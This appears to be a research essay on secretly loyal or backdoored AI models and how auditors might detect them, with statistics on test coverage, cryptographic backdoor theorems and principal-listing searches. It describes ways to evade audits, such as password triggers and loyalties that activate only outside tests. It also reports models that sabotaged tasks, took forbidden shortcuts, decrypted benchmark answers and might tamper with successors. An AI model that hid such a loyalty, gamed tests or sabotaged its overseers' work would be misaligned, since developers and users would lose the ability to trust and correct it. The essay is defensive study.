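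The measurements by Lamerton and Roger support Kwon, but less strongly than they first appear to. Their simple backdoor, about being fed up with the sunset, worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the narrow loyalty took a file of about 60,000 conversations to reach an activation rate of about 70%. But after about 1,000 examples, the backdoored model still declared its love in response to 21% of inputs that did not contain the trigger, and this rate did not fall to 1% until 16,000 examples. The loyalty's training file also included conversations that taught the model when not to act. If both models have to be precise, the gap in training data is closer to fourfold than sixtyfold.

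By the commenter's argument, a model with more knowledge should be easier to make loyal. Lamerton and Roger's largest model was about twenty times the size of their smallest, yet both ended at 70%. This is weak evidence against the commenter, since the larger model may have reached 70% sooner. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model will adopt a general goal, because the loyalty was conditional and involved only a narrow action. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build the broader kinds of loyalty with current methods.

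### When training produces something else

The attacker may also end up with a model that has the wrong disposition. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an attacker who wants to plant a loyalty has to solve a version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting a model to pursue the goal its trainers intend. Banerjee cites an experiment in which researchers trained models only on insecure code, and the models then endorsed violence and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. A model like that would be of little use to a principal and would attract attention.

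An attacker who has planted a fixed response to a phrase can check that it works by typing the phrase. An unconditional loyalty is harder to check, and the attacker faces much the same difficulty as an auditor. If the model behaves well in a thousand tests, it may be waiting for a better opportunity to act on the loyalty, but it may also have no loyalty or be loyal to something else.

In the worst case, the attacker hands power to systems that seem loyal but have a different hidden goal, and both the attacker and the defenders lose. This risk should make attackers hesitate, but according to the essay it probably wouldn't stop many of them, since some might accept a 90% chance of an AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

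### Recognising the principal

A model that serves someone over a long period probably has to recognise them, both to keep up with what they want and to tell their instructions apart from other people's. A purchasing assistant that is loyal to a supplier but never hears from it might keep promoting latex gloves after the supplier has switched to nitrile. A simple backdoor doesn't have to recognise anyone, because a phrase that triggers a sentence of praise works no matter who types it.

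Somebody else might steal or imitate whatever the model accepts as proof of identity. A competitor who learned the supplier's password could give the assistant orders, and an auditor could pose as the supplier to see how the assistant responds. The attacker could make the model harder to convince, but then it might ignore the real principal.

### Banerjee's three conditions

Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty can cause catastrophic harm only if three conditions hold at once: the attacker can give the model the intended loyalty, the model can hide it from its developer and other overseers, and the model has the ability and access to advance the principal's goals.

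Banerjee thinks the loyalty condition is already met or nearly met. Lamerton and Roger's results support this for narrow loyalties, but nobody has shown it for unconditional ones.

The concealment condition is the least certain of the three. Developers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and can deny a model any private channel. This makes concealment harder for a model than for a human spy, who can plan in silence and pass notes unseen. Banerjee compares the model to a sleeper agent permanently wired to a brain scanner. The developers' advantage may shrink as models improve. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

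Banerjee thinks any one of three abilities would meet the capability condition: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, or control of robots and other physical systems. Banerjee calls superhuman persuasion speculative and expects control of physical systems to take longer, so the nearest danger is a model that can train its own successor. In *Secretly loyal AIs* (October 2025), Banerjee wrote that an attacker would gain nothing valuable by planting a loyalty in Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus because the model was not intelligent enough to make use of it.

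AI systems now do much more of this research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the work AI performs. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by Anthropic's figures, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work from start to finish, while people set a high-level goal, supervised and checked the work, and made the final decisions. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in early September, but it was weakest at deciding what to do and needed frequent human help on tasks longer than four hours.

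Outside evaluators have also found limits. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the research group tried six recent models on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, examined Anthropic's models as they stood in mid-July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

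If the capability condition requires a model that can train its successor without human help, public evidence from late 2026 does not show that any model meets it. Pistillo and colleagues write that people still set the broad direction of research and approve the most important steps, although AI companies expect to automate the whole process between 2027 and 2028.

However, a model may not need full autonomy to pass on a loyalty. A capable model might only need to work on a part of its successor's training that nobody checks closely. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. Banerjee and Aarne doubted in June that current models could tamper with a successor, but Claude's share of the work has grown quickly, so a loyal model would have more opportunities to try.

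## Why tests miss a loyalty whose activation condition is unknown

A model with a conditional loyalty may pass an audit simply because nobody gave it an input that met the condition. The argument that this will usually happen has four premises:

1. An audit tries a finite number of inputs.
2. The activation condition rarely occurs among them by chance.
3. When the condition is absent, the model behaves like an untampered one.
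4. Nothing cheap tells the auditor which inputs come closer to the condition.

If all four premises are true, most disloyal models pass, so a pass is weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty. The premise that audits are finite is undisputed, but the other three hold for some activation conditions and fail for others. The value of an audit therefore depends heavily on which condition the attacker chose.

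### How many tests it takes

Let p be the share of all inputs that meet the condition, and let r be the activation rate on those inputs. A test picked at random from all inputs activates the loyalty with probability pr. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − pr)ⁿ.

Suppose one input in 700,000 meets the condition and the activation rate is 70%, as in Lamerton and Roger's main models. Then pr is one in a million. After 100,000 tests, there is still about a 90% chance that the loyalty has never activated, and it takes about three million tests to bring that chance down to 5%. But over a billion uses, the loyalty activates about 1,000 times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

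If n tests produce no activations, an auditor can use the formula to conclude with 95% confidence that pr is below about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 0.05. So after 100,000 clean tests, pr could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 activations in a billion uses.

These figures overstate what the auditor learns, for two reasons. First, a reviewer has to notice when the loyalty activates. If reviewers recognise only one in five of the purchasing assistant's slanted recommendations, the chance of missing the loyalty in 100,000 tests rises from 90% to 98%. Second, real tests are seldom independent. For each scripted technique, Lamerton and Roger wrote ten prompts and sampled each three times. That produced 30 answers but only ten chances for the condition to appear in a prompt. An auditor who generates 100,000 tenders from one template has much the same problem.

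### What a pass is worth

Suppose ten of 1,000 models are secretly loyal, so a model picked at random has a 1% chance of being loyal. An audit that catches 10% of loyal models and never flags a clean one will catch one of the ten. The other nine pass along with the 990 clean models, so about 0.9% of the models that pass are loyal (9 in 999), and the auditor has learned almost nothing from a pass. If the audit instead catches 90% of loyal models, only one loyal model passes, and the share falls to about 0.1% (1 in 991).

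In general, if a share π of models is loyal before the audit and the audit catches a fraction s of those, the loyal share among the models that pass is π(1 − s)/(1 − πs). If the chance that a single test catches the loyalty, pr, is one in a million, then the weaker of the two audits, which catches it about 10% of the time, takes 100,000 tests. The stronger one, which catches it about 90% of the time, would need about 2.3 million.

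An auditor doesn't know pr, so they have to consider the conditions an attacker might have chosen. Suppose five of the ten loyal models respond to a common topic and five to a random password, and the audit catches only the five that respond to the topic. The share of loyal models falls from 1% to 0.5%, but all the remaining loyal models respond to a password. Passing the audit is therefore strong evidence that a model has no loyalty tied to a common topic, but no evidence against one tied to a password.

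### Whether the condition will come up by chance

The strongest objection to the argument is that a condition helps the attacker only if it occurs in real use, so tests that resemble real use should find it. If an auditor runs n tests drawn from the same mix as N real uses, and the loyalty activates A times in those N uses, the expected number of activations during the audit is A × n/N.

If auditors run 100,000 tests on a model that will be used a billion times, an attacker who wants 1,000 activations should expect 0.1 during the audit, so the tests will probably trigger none. An attacker who wants 100,000 should expect ten, and the chance that the tests trigger none is about one in 22,000. The objection is therefore strongest against attackers who need volume, such as one who wants a coding assistant to put security flaws into a lot of software. It also has force when the model has a narrow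 job. If the hospital group runs 2,000 tenders a year and the supplier wants the assistant to slant 40 of them, 200 realistic test tenders would have only about a 2% chance of never triggering the loyalty, although a reviewer would still have to recognise a slanted recommendation.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of testing developed by OpenAI that comes close to this ideal. The method takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders then look for misbehaviour. Applied in retrospect, the method would have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 had begun using its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For the later GPT-5.4, the method predicted this behaviour in 1.7 of every 100,000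 conversations, but the true figure was 35.2. Despite this large error, the method can detect a behaviour this common.

Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, the simulation would miss it about 90% of the time. They suggest that future versions could oversample riskier conversations and correct for the bias afterwards, but a developer can do this only with some idea of what makes a conversation risky. Their sample also left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from other companies' software, so it would probably not cover a purchasing assistant that reads tender documents.

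Some attackers need very few activations, and an attacker who hopes to seize power may need only one, at the right moment. In that case, even a very large audit of realistic conversations has little chance of meeting the condition. Replaying last year's conversations also won't reveal a condition that lies in the future, such as a date or the outbreak of a war.

The objection fails completely when the trigger is something a person has to supply, such as a password. A random eight-character password made of upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits has 62⁸ possibilities, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁴. Trying them all at a billion attempts a day would take about 600 years, and the auditor would not know the password's length or even that there was one. More realistic tests would not help, because the condition doesn't occur in real use either until someone enters the password. The attacker does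 still have to get the password to the model.

### Whether the model looks clean the rest of the time

Lamerton and Roger compared their loyal models with the originals in everyday conversation. They measured the difference in the probabilities each model assigned to every possible next fragment of text, which determine what a model writes. The average gap was below 0.006 nats, where zero means the two are identical. An auditor comparing both models on everyday conversations would see almost no difference.

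However, an average can hide frequent errors in one kind of conversation. The gap for the looser comparison model was 0.0052, about the same as for the others, even though it erred in 22% of conversations that lacked the condition but resembled those meant to trigger the loyalty. Thirteen tests with such conversations would have a 95% chance of exposing the model. The more precise models had an error rate of at most 2.5%, so the same chance of exposing them would require at least 120 tests.

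The premise that the model shows no sign of its loyalty outside the activation condition therefore holds far from that condition but is less reliable close to it. This leakage helps an auditor only if they test the right subject. The true leakage rates may also be lower than the measured ones, because the automated judge over-counted.

### Whether anything can guide the search

Something rare is much easier to find if the searcher can tell when they are getting closer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses this to estimate the probability of extreme behaviour, such as a very long answer. Its method generates prompts at random, keeps those that produce the longest answers, searches near them for prompts that produce still longer ones, and repeats. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, six rounds reach behaviour with a probability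 of one in a million. The method needed as few as 200 queries and no access to the models' internals.

It works because answers can be any length. A password has no such intermediate steps if the attacker has trained the model to respond only to an exact match, since a guess with seven of the eight characters right produces the same ordinary answer as a guess with none. Topics and situations can have them. Lamerton and Roger's looser model responded to politicians who resembled its principal, so an auditor who stumbled on one of them would have had a clue to follow. But the auditor would also have needed a way to measure how disloyal an answer was, and for the purchasing assistant that means already having a supplier in mind.

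The result also depends on how the auditor generates the prompts. Eshra and colleagues found that the estimated probabilities varied substantially between methods. They warn that the estimates do not show how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study a different kind of rarity, where a model gives a harmful answer only occasionally when asked the same question repeatedly. They put 313 harmful questions to several models and found that a single answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked each one once, but to 74% of them at least once when asked each one 10,000 times. To avoid asking so often, they alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and adjust the results to estimate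 how often the original model would give such answers. With 500 samples they can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues' method would help with a loyalty that seldom activated even when its condition was present. The loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's models activated so often that an auditor with the right conversation would need only a few attempts. The difficulty is finding that conversation, and the method doesn't help with this because it starts from an input the auditor already has. An auditor with white-box access may instead be able to reconstruct a trigger from the model's internals, without guessing inputs.

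### Why forecasts from small samples may fail

Jones and colleagues try to forecast rare behaviour before anyone has seen it. They give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour. For n queries with elicitation probabilities e₁, e₂, ..., eₙ, the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour is 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)...(1 − eₙ). A developer can therefore measure the risk from queries that have not yet produced the behaviour.

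Most of the risk usually comes from the few worst queries, and Jones and colleagues forecast how bad these get as the number of queries grows. They convert each elicitation probability e into a score, −log(−log e). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

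A trigger can make the line useless. Suppose an auditor measures elicitation probabilities for 1,000 tenders, and one tender in 700,000 meets the activation condition. There is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 meets it. If none does, the ten highest scores reflect only the assistant's ordinary errors, and the line might predict that the worst of a million tenders has an elicitation probability of 1%. A tender that meets the condition has an elicitation probability of 70%. The line does not predict this jump because it describes only how ordinary errors grow.

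The method assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the test set is large enough to show how the extremes behave. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small, and that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. In their experiments, they never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and they did not test the method on models with planted triggers. The method might do better with a loosely learned loyalty, where the elicitation probability climbs gradually as a conversation comes to resemble the condition.

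### What mathematicians have proved

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no test can detect a backdoor, whereas a better test might overcome the practical difficulties described so far. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but this will miss odd behaviour on rare inputs. The company could secretly sell applicants a way to alter a few details of their application so that the model always approves it.

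The first theorem covers black-box audits. For any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), an attacker can make a backdoored version and a secret key that lets the attacker change the classifier's decision on any input by altering the input slightly. No efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ, even if it queries both as often as its running time allows. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does most of modern cryptography.

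A second group of results covers white-box audits, but only for two simple ways of training a classifier. With these methods, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even given the complete model and its training data. One result assumes that it is hard to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the other that it is hard to find a tightly connected group hidden in a large random network.

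These theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that ordinary training would produce one, and they concern classifiers instead of large language models. They also apply only to backdoors activated by inputs that almost never occur in ordinary data, because an efficient test could find any other backdoor by random sampling. This makes them a good guide to loyalties with a secret password. A loyalty that activates whenever someone discusses sanctions on North Korea cannot be undetectable in this sense, because people often discuss them.

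Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an advantage that an auditor lacks before release, which is a look at the suspicious input itself. They describe a game:

- The attacker chooses a clean function and a distribution of inputs.
- Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
- The attacker makes a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but differs from the clean function on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
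- The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which.

With unlimited computing power, the best defender is right with probability max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)), where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions and Θ means "up to a constant factor". The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. If d is 1,000, the defender is almost always right when the backdoor affects one input in a billion, but the guarantee is no better than a coin toss when it affects one in 100.

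A backdoored function that differs from the clean one on only a tiny set of inputs has to behave unusually on them, and a defender looking at one of those inputs can notice that the output doesn't fit with how the function behaves elsewhere. A rarer trigger therefore makes this defender's job easier, although it is harder for an auditor testing random inputs to find.

Defenders with realistic computing power do less well. Christiano and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, that class has an efficient defence when ε is small enough. For decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions), if all inputs are equally likely, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, no efficient defence can do meaningfully better than guessing. This result assumes that some functions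 are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions), and that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

The possibility results assume that the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the defender would have no way to tell which function was clean and which was backdoored, and no defence would work. A random password fits this assumption fairly well, but a condition chosen to suit the principal does not. The results also concern a defender who sees the trigger when it arrives, so they are more encouraging for monitoring a model in use than for auditing it beforehand. In discussing models that become deceptive without an attacker, Christiano and colleagues add that access to the training process might make detection feasible even when the model itself is unreadable.

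### When the condition is "not being tested"

An attacker could also make the loyalty activate only when the model is not being tested. This condition would hold in nearly all real use and in almost no tests. The 3/n bound would then be worthless, because it assumes that the condition is as common in tests as in use. If the model recognises every test, running more of them would not help. An unconditionally loyal model could also hide its loyalty during tests, even if the attacker had not built in this condition.

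Models can recognise many tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it to sort tests from real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. The tests were often recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-like questions. When nobody asked, the model brought up testing less often, mentioning in its reasoning that it was being tested in 1.2–26.8% of samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.018% from real use.

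*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

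Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' responses to warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring did, and correct and false descriptions had opposite effects.

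*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect from a small experiment. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the added line also hints at what the test measures.

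Anthropic's figures suggest that its models are becoming more sensitive to being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's tools linked an internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

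A model may also misbehave while suspecting a test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in a simulated AI laboratory and asked them to run an experiment they had reason to object to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it remarked that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. The difference means little with so few runs. Lynch and colleagues also caution that a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

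As far as anyone knows, none of these models had a planted loyalty. The experiments show that an attacker could rely on a current model to recognise many tests, but they don't show that anyone has made a loyalty depend reliably on that recognition.

The natural remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. In Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations, GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Simulating a coding agent's work is harder because the tools' responses must be simulated too. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate those responses, then asked GPT-5.4 to pick the real transcript from pairs of one real and one simulated. When the imitating model had little information, GPT-5.4 chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original conversation, the code and records of past responses,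 GPT-5.4 chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

A loyalty that activates whenever the model classifies a conversation as real use rather than a test would be active in most such simulations. An auditor might then find it with only a few hundred relevant conversations, if the graders could recognise disloyal behaviour. An attacker could guard against this by also requiring a password, because no conversation recorded before the attack would contain the password.

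## Why not knowing whom the model serves makes the search harder

An activation condition can be almost anything, but only a limited number of people and organisations have the means and motive to plant a loyalty. An auditor could therefore list possible principals and test the model for loyalty to each. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon argues that this gives defenders a starting point they lack against ordinary backdoors. For example, an auditor can investigate whether a model is loyal to its developer, which is a narrower question than whether it has any backdoor.

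Banerjee estimates that about 25 possible principals deserve high priority: senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, senior officials in the United States and allied governments who might misuse a loyal model, and the leaders of AI companies. Including every technical insider with access to a leading developer's training systems would add an estimated 500 to 2,000 lower-priority principals. Banerjee considers either number small enough to work through. But 25 leaves little room, since counting just one person for each of the four adversaries, the United States, a dozen allies and half a dozen companies already gives 23.

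Kwon adds that a shorter list does not make the search easy, because each check takes much more work. An auditor can verify a suspected trigger by entering it and looking at the output, but verifying a loyalty requires tests covering many situations in which the principal has something at stake, and the auditor then has to tell systematic favouritism from noise.

### Who might be missing from the list

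The argument works only if the real principal is on the list. Banerjee's longer list would include the employee who tampered with the purchasing assistant but not the glove supplier the assistant favours, so an auditor who tested for loyalty to the employee would find none.

Banerjee drew up the list with catastrophic harm in mind, so it makes sense to leave out glove suppliers. A general list for commercial fraud would have to include millions of firms, but the hospital group can list every company that has bid for its contracts. How complete a list can be depends on what harm the auditor is worried about and where the model will be used.

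Even a careful list of possible principals would omit some. A model may be loyal to an office, so a test that names the current holder stops being informative when someone else takes over. A manufacturer may sell through a distributor it secretly owns, and if the model favours the distributor, a test using the manufacturer's name shows no favouritism. Banerjee and Aarne also include terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents among possible attackers, and an AI agent that tampered with another model for its own purposes might have no name to list.

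### When the principal commissions the audit

A principal may also decide who audits the model and what the auditor looks for. A chief executive who has secretly secured the model's personal loyalty could commission a thorough search for loyalty to foreign governments and publish the clean result.

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argue that the US executive branch has good reason to look for loyalty to an AI company or a foreign state, but not for loyalty to itself. It also has leverage over developers, because it awards contracts, licenses chip exports and brings antitrust cases. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. A company might bias its model towards the administration to win business, even if no one asked it to.

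Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up a technical team outside the executive branch with legal authority to test the models the government uses. They suggest that independent researchers audit commercial models until then, since many officials use the same ones as the public. Such an audit would miss a loyalty that existed only in a version supplied to the government, but one interested party would still find it harder to control the whole list of suspects.

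### Searching for the principal and the condition together

If the loyalty is conditional, testing for the right principal reveals nothing unless the activation condition is also present. Lamerton and Roger therefore describe a search through every pairing of a possible principal with a possible condition. They suggest running about 20 conversations per pair with Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the user and questions another. An AI judge then assesses each one.

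Pairing 25 principals with 100 conditions gives 2,500 pairs to test, which takes 50,000 conversations. Increasing the number of principals to 2,000 raises this to 200,000 pairs and 4 million conversations. Lamerton and Roger call a brute-force search of even a moderately broad set of possibilities "computationally prohibitive".

That seems too strong for these numbers. If each conversation and its assessment cost a dollar, the smaller search would cost $50,000 and the larger one $4 million. Few outside auditors could pay for the larger search, but a leading AI company could. An auditor can also reduce the number of conversations. A tender with five bidders tests for loyalty to five suppliers at once. And if a loyalty activates in 70% of suitable conversations, three conversations have a 97% chance of revealing it, so an auditor could start with three per pair and run the remaining 17 only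 for pairs that look suspicious.

For some loyalties, though, even 20 conversations would be too few. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on data with a smaller share of loyal examples. In two of them, 20 Petri conversations with the correct principal and condition never activated the loyalty.

The bigger problem is the figure of 100 conditions, which is valid only if somebody can list 100 possibilities that include the real one. An attacker can combine conditions, and 100 simple ones make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Testing 25 principals against every pair would take about 2.5 million conversations, and testing them against every triple would take about 81 million. A random password would not be on the list even with a larger budget. Kwon accepts that listing principals helps less when a password triggers the loyalty.

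Lamerton and Roger suggest ranking the candidates by how plausible the threat is and using similarities in meaning or behaviour to discard unpromising conditions. Kwon suggests screening models for general anomalies first, then testing the suspicious ones for loyalty to particular principals. Both would save a lot of work if the loyalty leaves some sign outside its exact condition.

### When the principal defines the condition

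The calculation treats the principal and the condition as independent, but an attacker may define one in terms of the other. For example, Lamerton and Roger's condition depended on what would benefit their politician, A, so a different principal would have meant a different condition.

The auditor can shorten the search by using one template, "the user's plan would help A", and replacing A with each principal's name, rather than trying 100 conditions for each principal. At 20 conversations per principal, 25 principals require 500 conversations and 2,000 principals require 40,000.

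The same dependence makes knowing the condition much less useful to an auditor who doesn't know the principal. In some of Lamerton and Roger's audits, the auditing model was told that the user had to want to help "the target entity" but not who that entity was, so it still had to guess which entity's supporter to play.

Attackers often have a reason to tie the condition to the principal's interests, since a loyalty is most useful when the principal has something to gain. An auditor could therefore start from what each principal wants. For the glove supplier, the auditor might test close bids, contract renewals and complaints about a rival's products. An unconditionally loyal model could also act in these situations, if it judged that safe enough. But the condition could be a password or a date unrelated to the principal, which this approach would not find.

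An auditor can get the details wrong and still find a loyalty that the model learned loosely. Lamerton and Roger's looser comparison model responded to politicians who resembled A, and it also showed the planted behaviour in 39% of conversations where the user's extreme views were against A.

### False alarms

Suppose an auditor tests a clean model for loyalty to each of 2,000 principals, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. About 100 tests will raise one. If the model is instead loyal to one of these principals, the auditor will have about 100 wrong names and at most one correct one. Even with only 25 principals, the chance of at least one false alarm is 72% if errors are independent. If the auditor separately tests 200,000 combinations of principal and condition, about 10,000 will raise false alarms.

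The auditor could demand stronger evidence from each check. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 2,000 checks at about 5%, each check can have a false-alarm rate of only one in 40,000. At that rate, the auditor will miss weak loyalties unless each check includes many more conversations. Repeating only the checks that raise an alarm takes fewer conversations. If the errors are independent, a second round reduces 100 false alarms to about five, and a third probably removes them all.

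Repeating a test only removes errors that arise by chance. A model trained on a lot of praise for one company may favour it every time. In Petri conversations where the auditor knew exactly what to look for, Lamerton and Roger's smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before anyone had tampered with it and in 40% afterwards, though there were only 20 conversations with each version. An auditor who saw only the 70% would have wrongly concluded that the original model had been tampered with.

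Models also invent loyalties when an auditor presses them to confess. Lamerton and Roger therefore told the AI judge in their scripted audits to accept a confession only if it named the right principal, condition and behaviour. Even so, they reviewed the 106 answers that the judge flagged and accepted only 71. An auditor who doesn't know the principal cannot check confessions this way.

### Matched controls

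A matched control helps separate loyalty from other causes by changing only the name of the supposed principal. The hospital group could submit the same bid twice, once in the favoured supplier's name and once in a competitor's. Any consistent difference in how the assistant rates them cannot come from the price or the delivery terms. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a comprehensive evaluation would need to test a prioritised set of principals this way, in situations where their interests are at stake. In a search through 25 principals, the other 24 can serve as controls for each one, so the controls require few extra tests.

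Lamerton and Roger tried this with their medium-sized model, using scripted techniques that stated both the supposed principal and the condition. The model revealed the loyalty in 9 of 50 answers (18%) when the script named A, and in 2 to 4 of 50 (4–8%) when it named one of four alternatives. The gap between A and the closest alternative could be chance, but A is less likely to have stood out from all four by chance.

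However, the assistant may also respond differently to two names because of what it knows about them. For example, it may know that one supplier recalled a batch of gloves last year. An invented competitor has no such history, but the assistant may then favor the real supplier just because it is familiar. Comparing the model with an untampered version would avoid this problem, since both would have much the same knowledge. But the auditor may not have a version they know is clean, especially if the attacker could have tampered with the model early in training.

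A model from another company is easier to obtain. Banerjee points out that one principal is unlikely to have compromised every leading developer, so models from different companies could check each other's work. But these models also disagree for reasons unrelated to secret loyalties. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with several others on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, and R1's answers consistently differed from theirs. Most of the comparison models were Western, though, and according to the paper, Chinese ones might have produced a different result.

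### Impersonating the principal

If a loyal model obeys its principal more readily than other people, an auditor can test for the loyalty by pretending to be the principal. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests making harmful requests in the name of each candidate and checking whether the model complies more often for one of them. With the purchasing assistant, the auditor could pose as each supplier's sales director and ask for competitors' confidential bids.

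Simply telling the model "I am X" would probably not work, because a competent attacker would have anticipated it. The essay therefore recommends that an auditor who can modify the model train it on documents that lead it to believe it is talking to the principal, or edit its written reasoning to the same effect. But if the model requires a password or a fact that only the principal knows, it may remain unconvinced and refuse the auditor, just as a model with no secret loyalty would.

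The test also depends on the model taking orders from its principal. Lamerton and Roger's models responded to the politician's extreme supporters, and nothing in their training made them obey the politician. Even a perfect impersonation of A might have revealed nothing.

A positive result can also mislead. A model with no secret loyalty may give more help to someone who claims to be a country's president or a senior employee of the model's developer, because it defers to authority. The auditor therefore needs controls of similar rank, such as another country's president or another supplier's sales director.

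The essay describes a related test that doesn't require a disguise, in which the auditor trains a copy of the model on text claiming that AIs secretly loyal to X tend to have some harmless trait, then checks whether the copy develops it. This could work only if the model somehow associates the description with itself. The auditor could also measure how likely the model is to complete the phrase "my secret loyalty is to" with different names, though famous names might score highly simply because they are famous. The essay warns that an attacker could prepare for all of these tests.

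### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

Even if a test showed that a model favours somebody, much would remain unproved, as two cases from 2025 illustrate. In the first, Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and insisting on a one-word answer. The model searched for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

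The apparent condition was a request for the model's own opinion on a controversial subject. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, the model ran a range of searches and produced a table comparing the arguments. When another user tried the original wording, the model instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the behaviour also appeared on questions about abortion and US immigration.

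Musk was the apparent beneficiary, because the model could present his opinions to users as its own. However, the model might have given the same answers without searching for his views.

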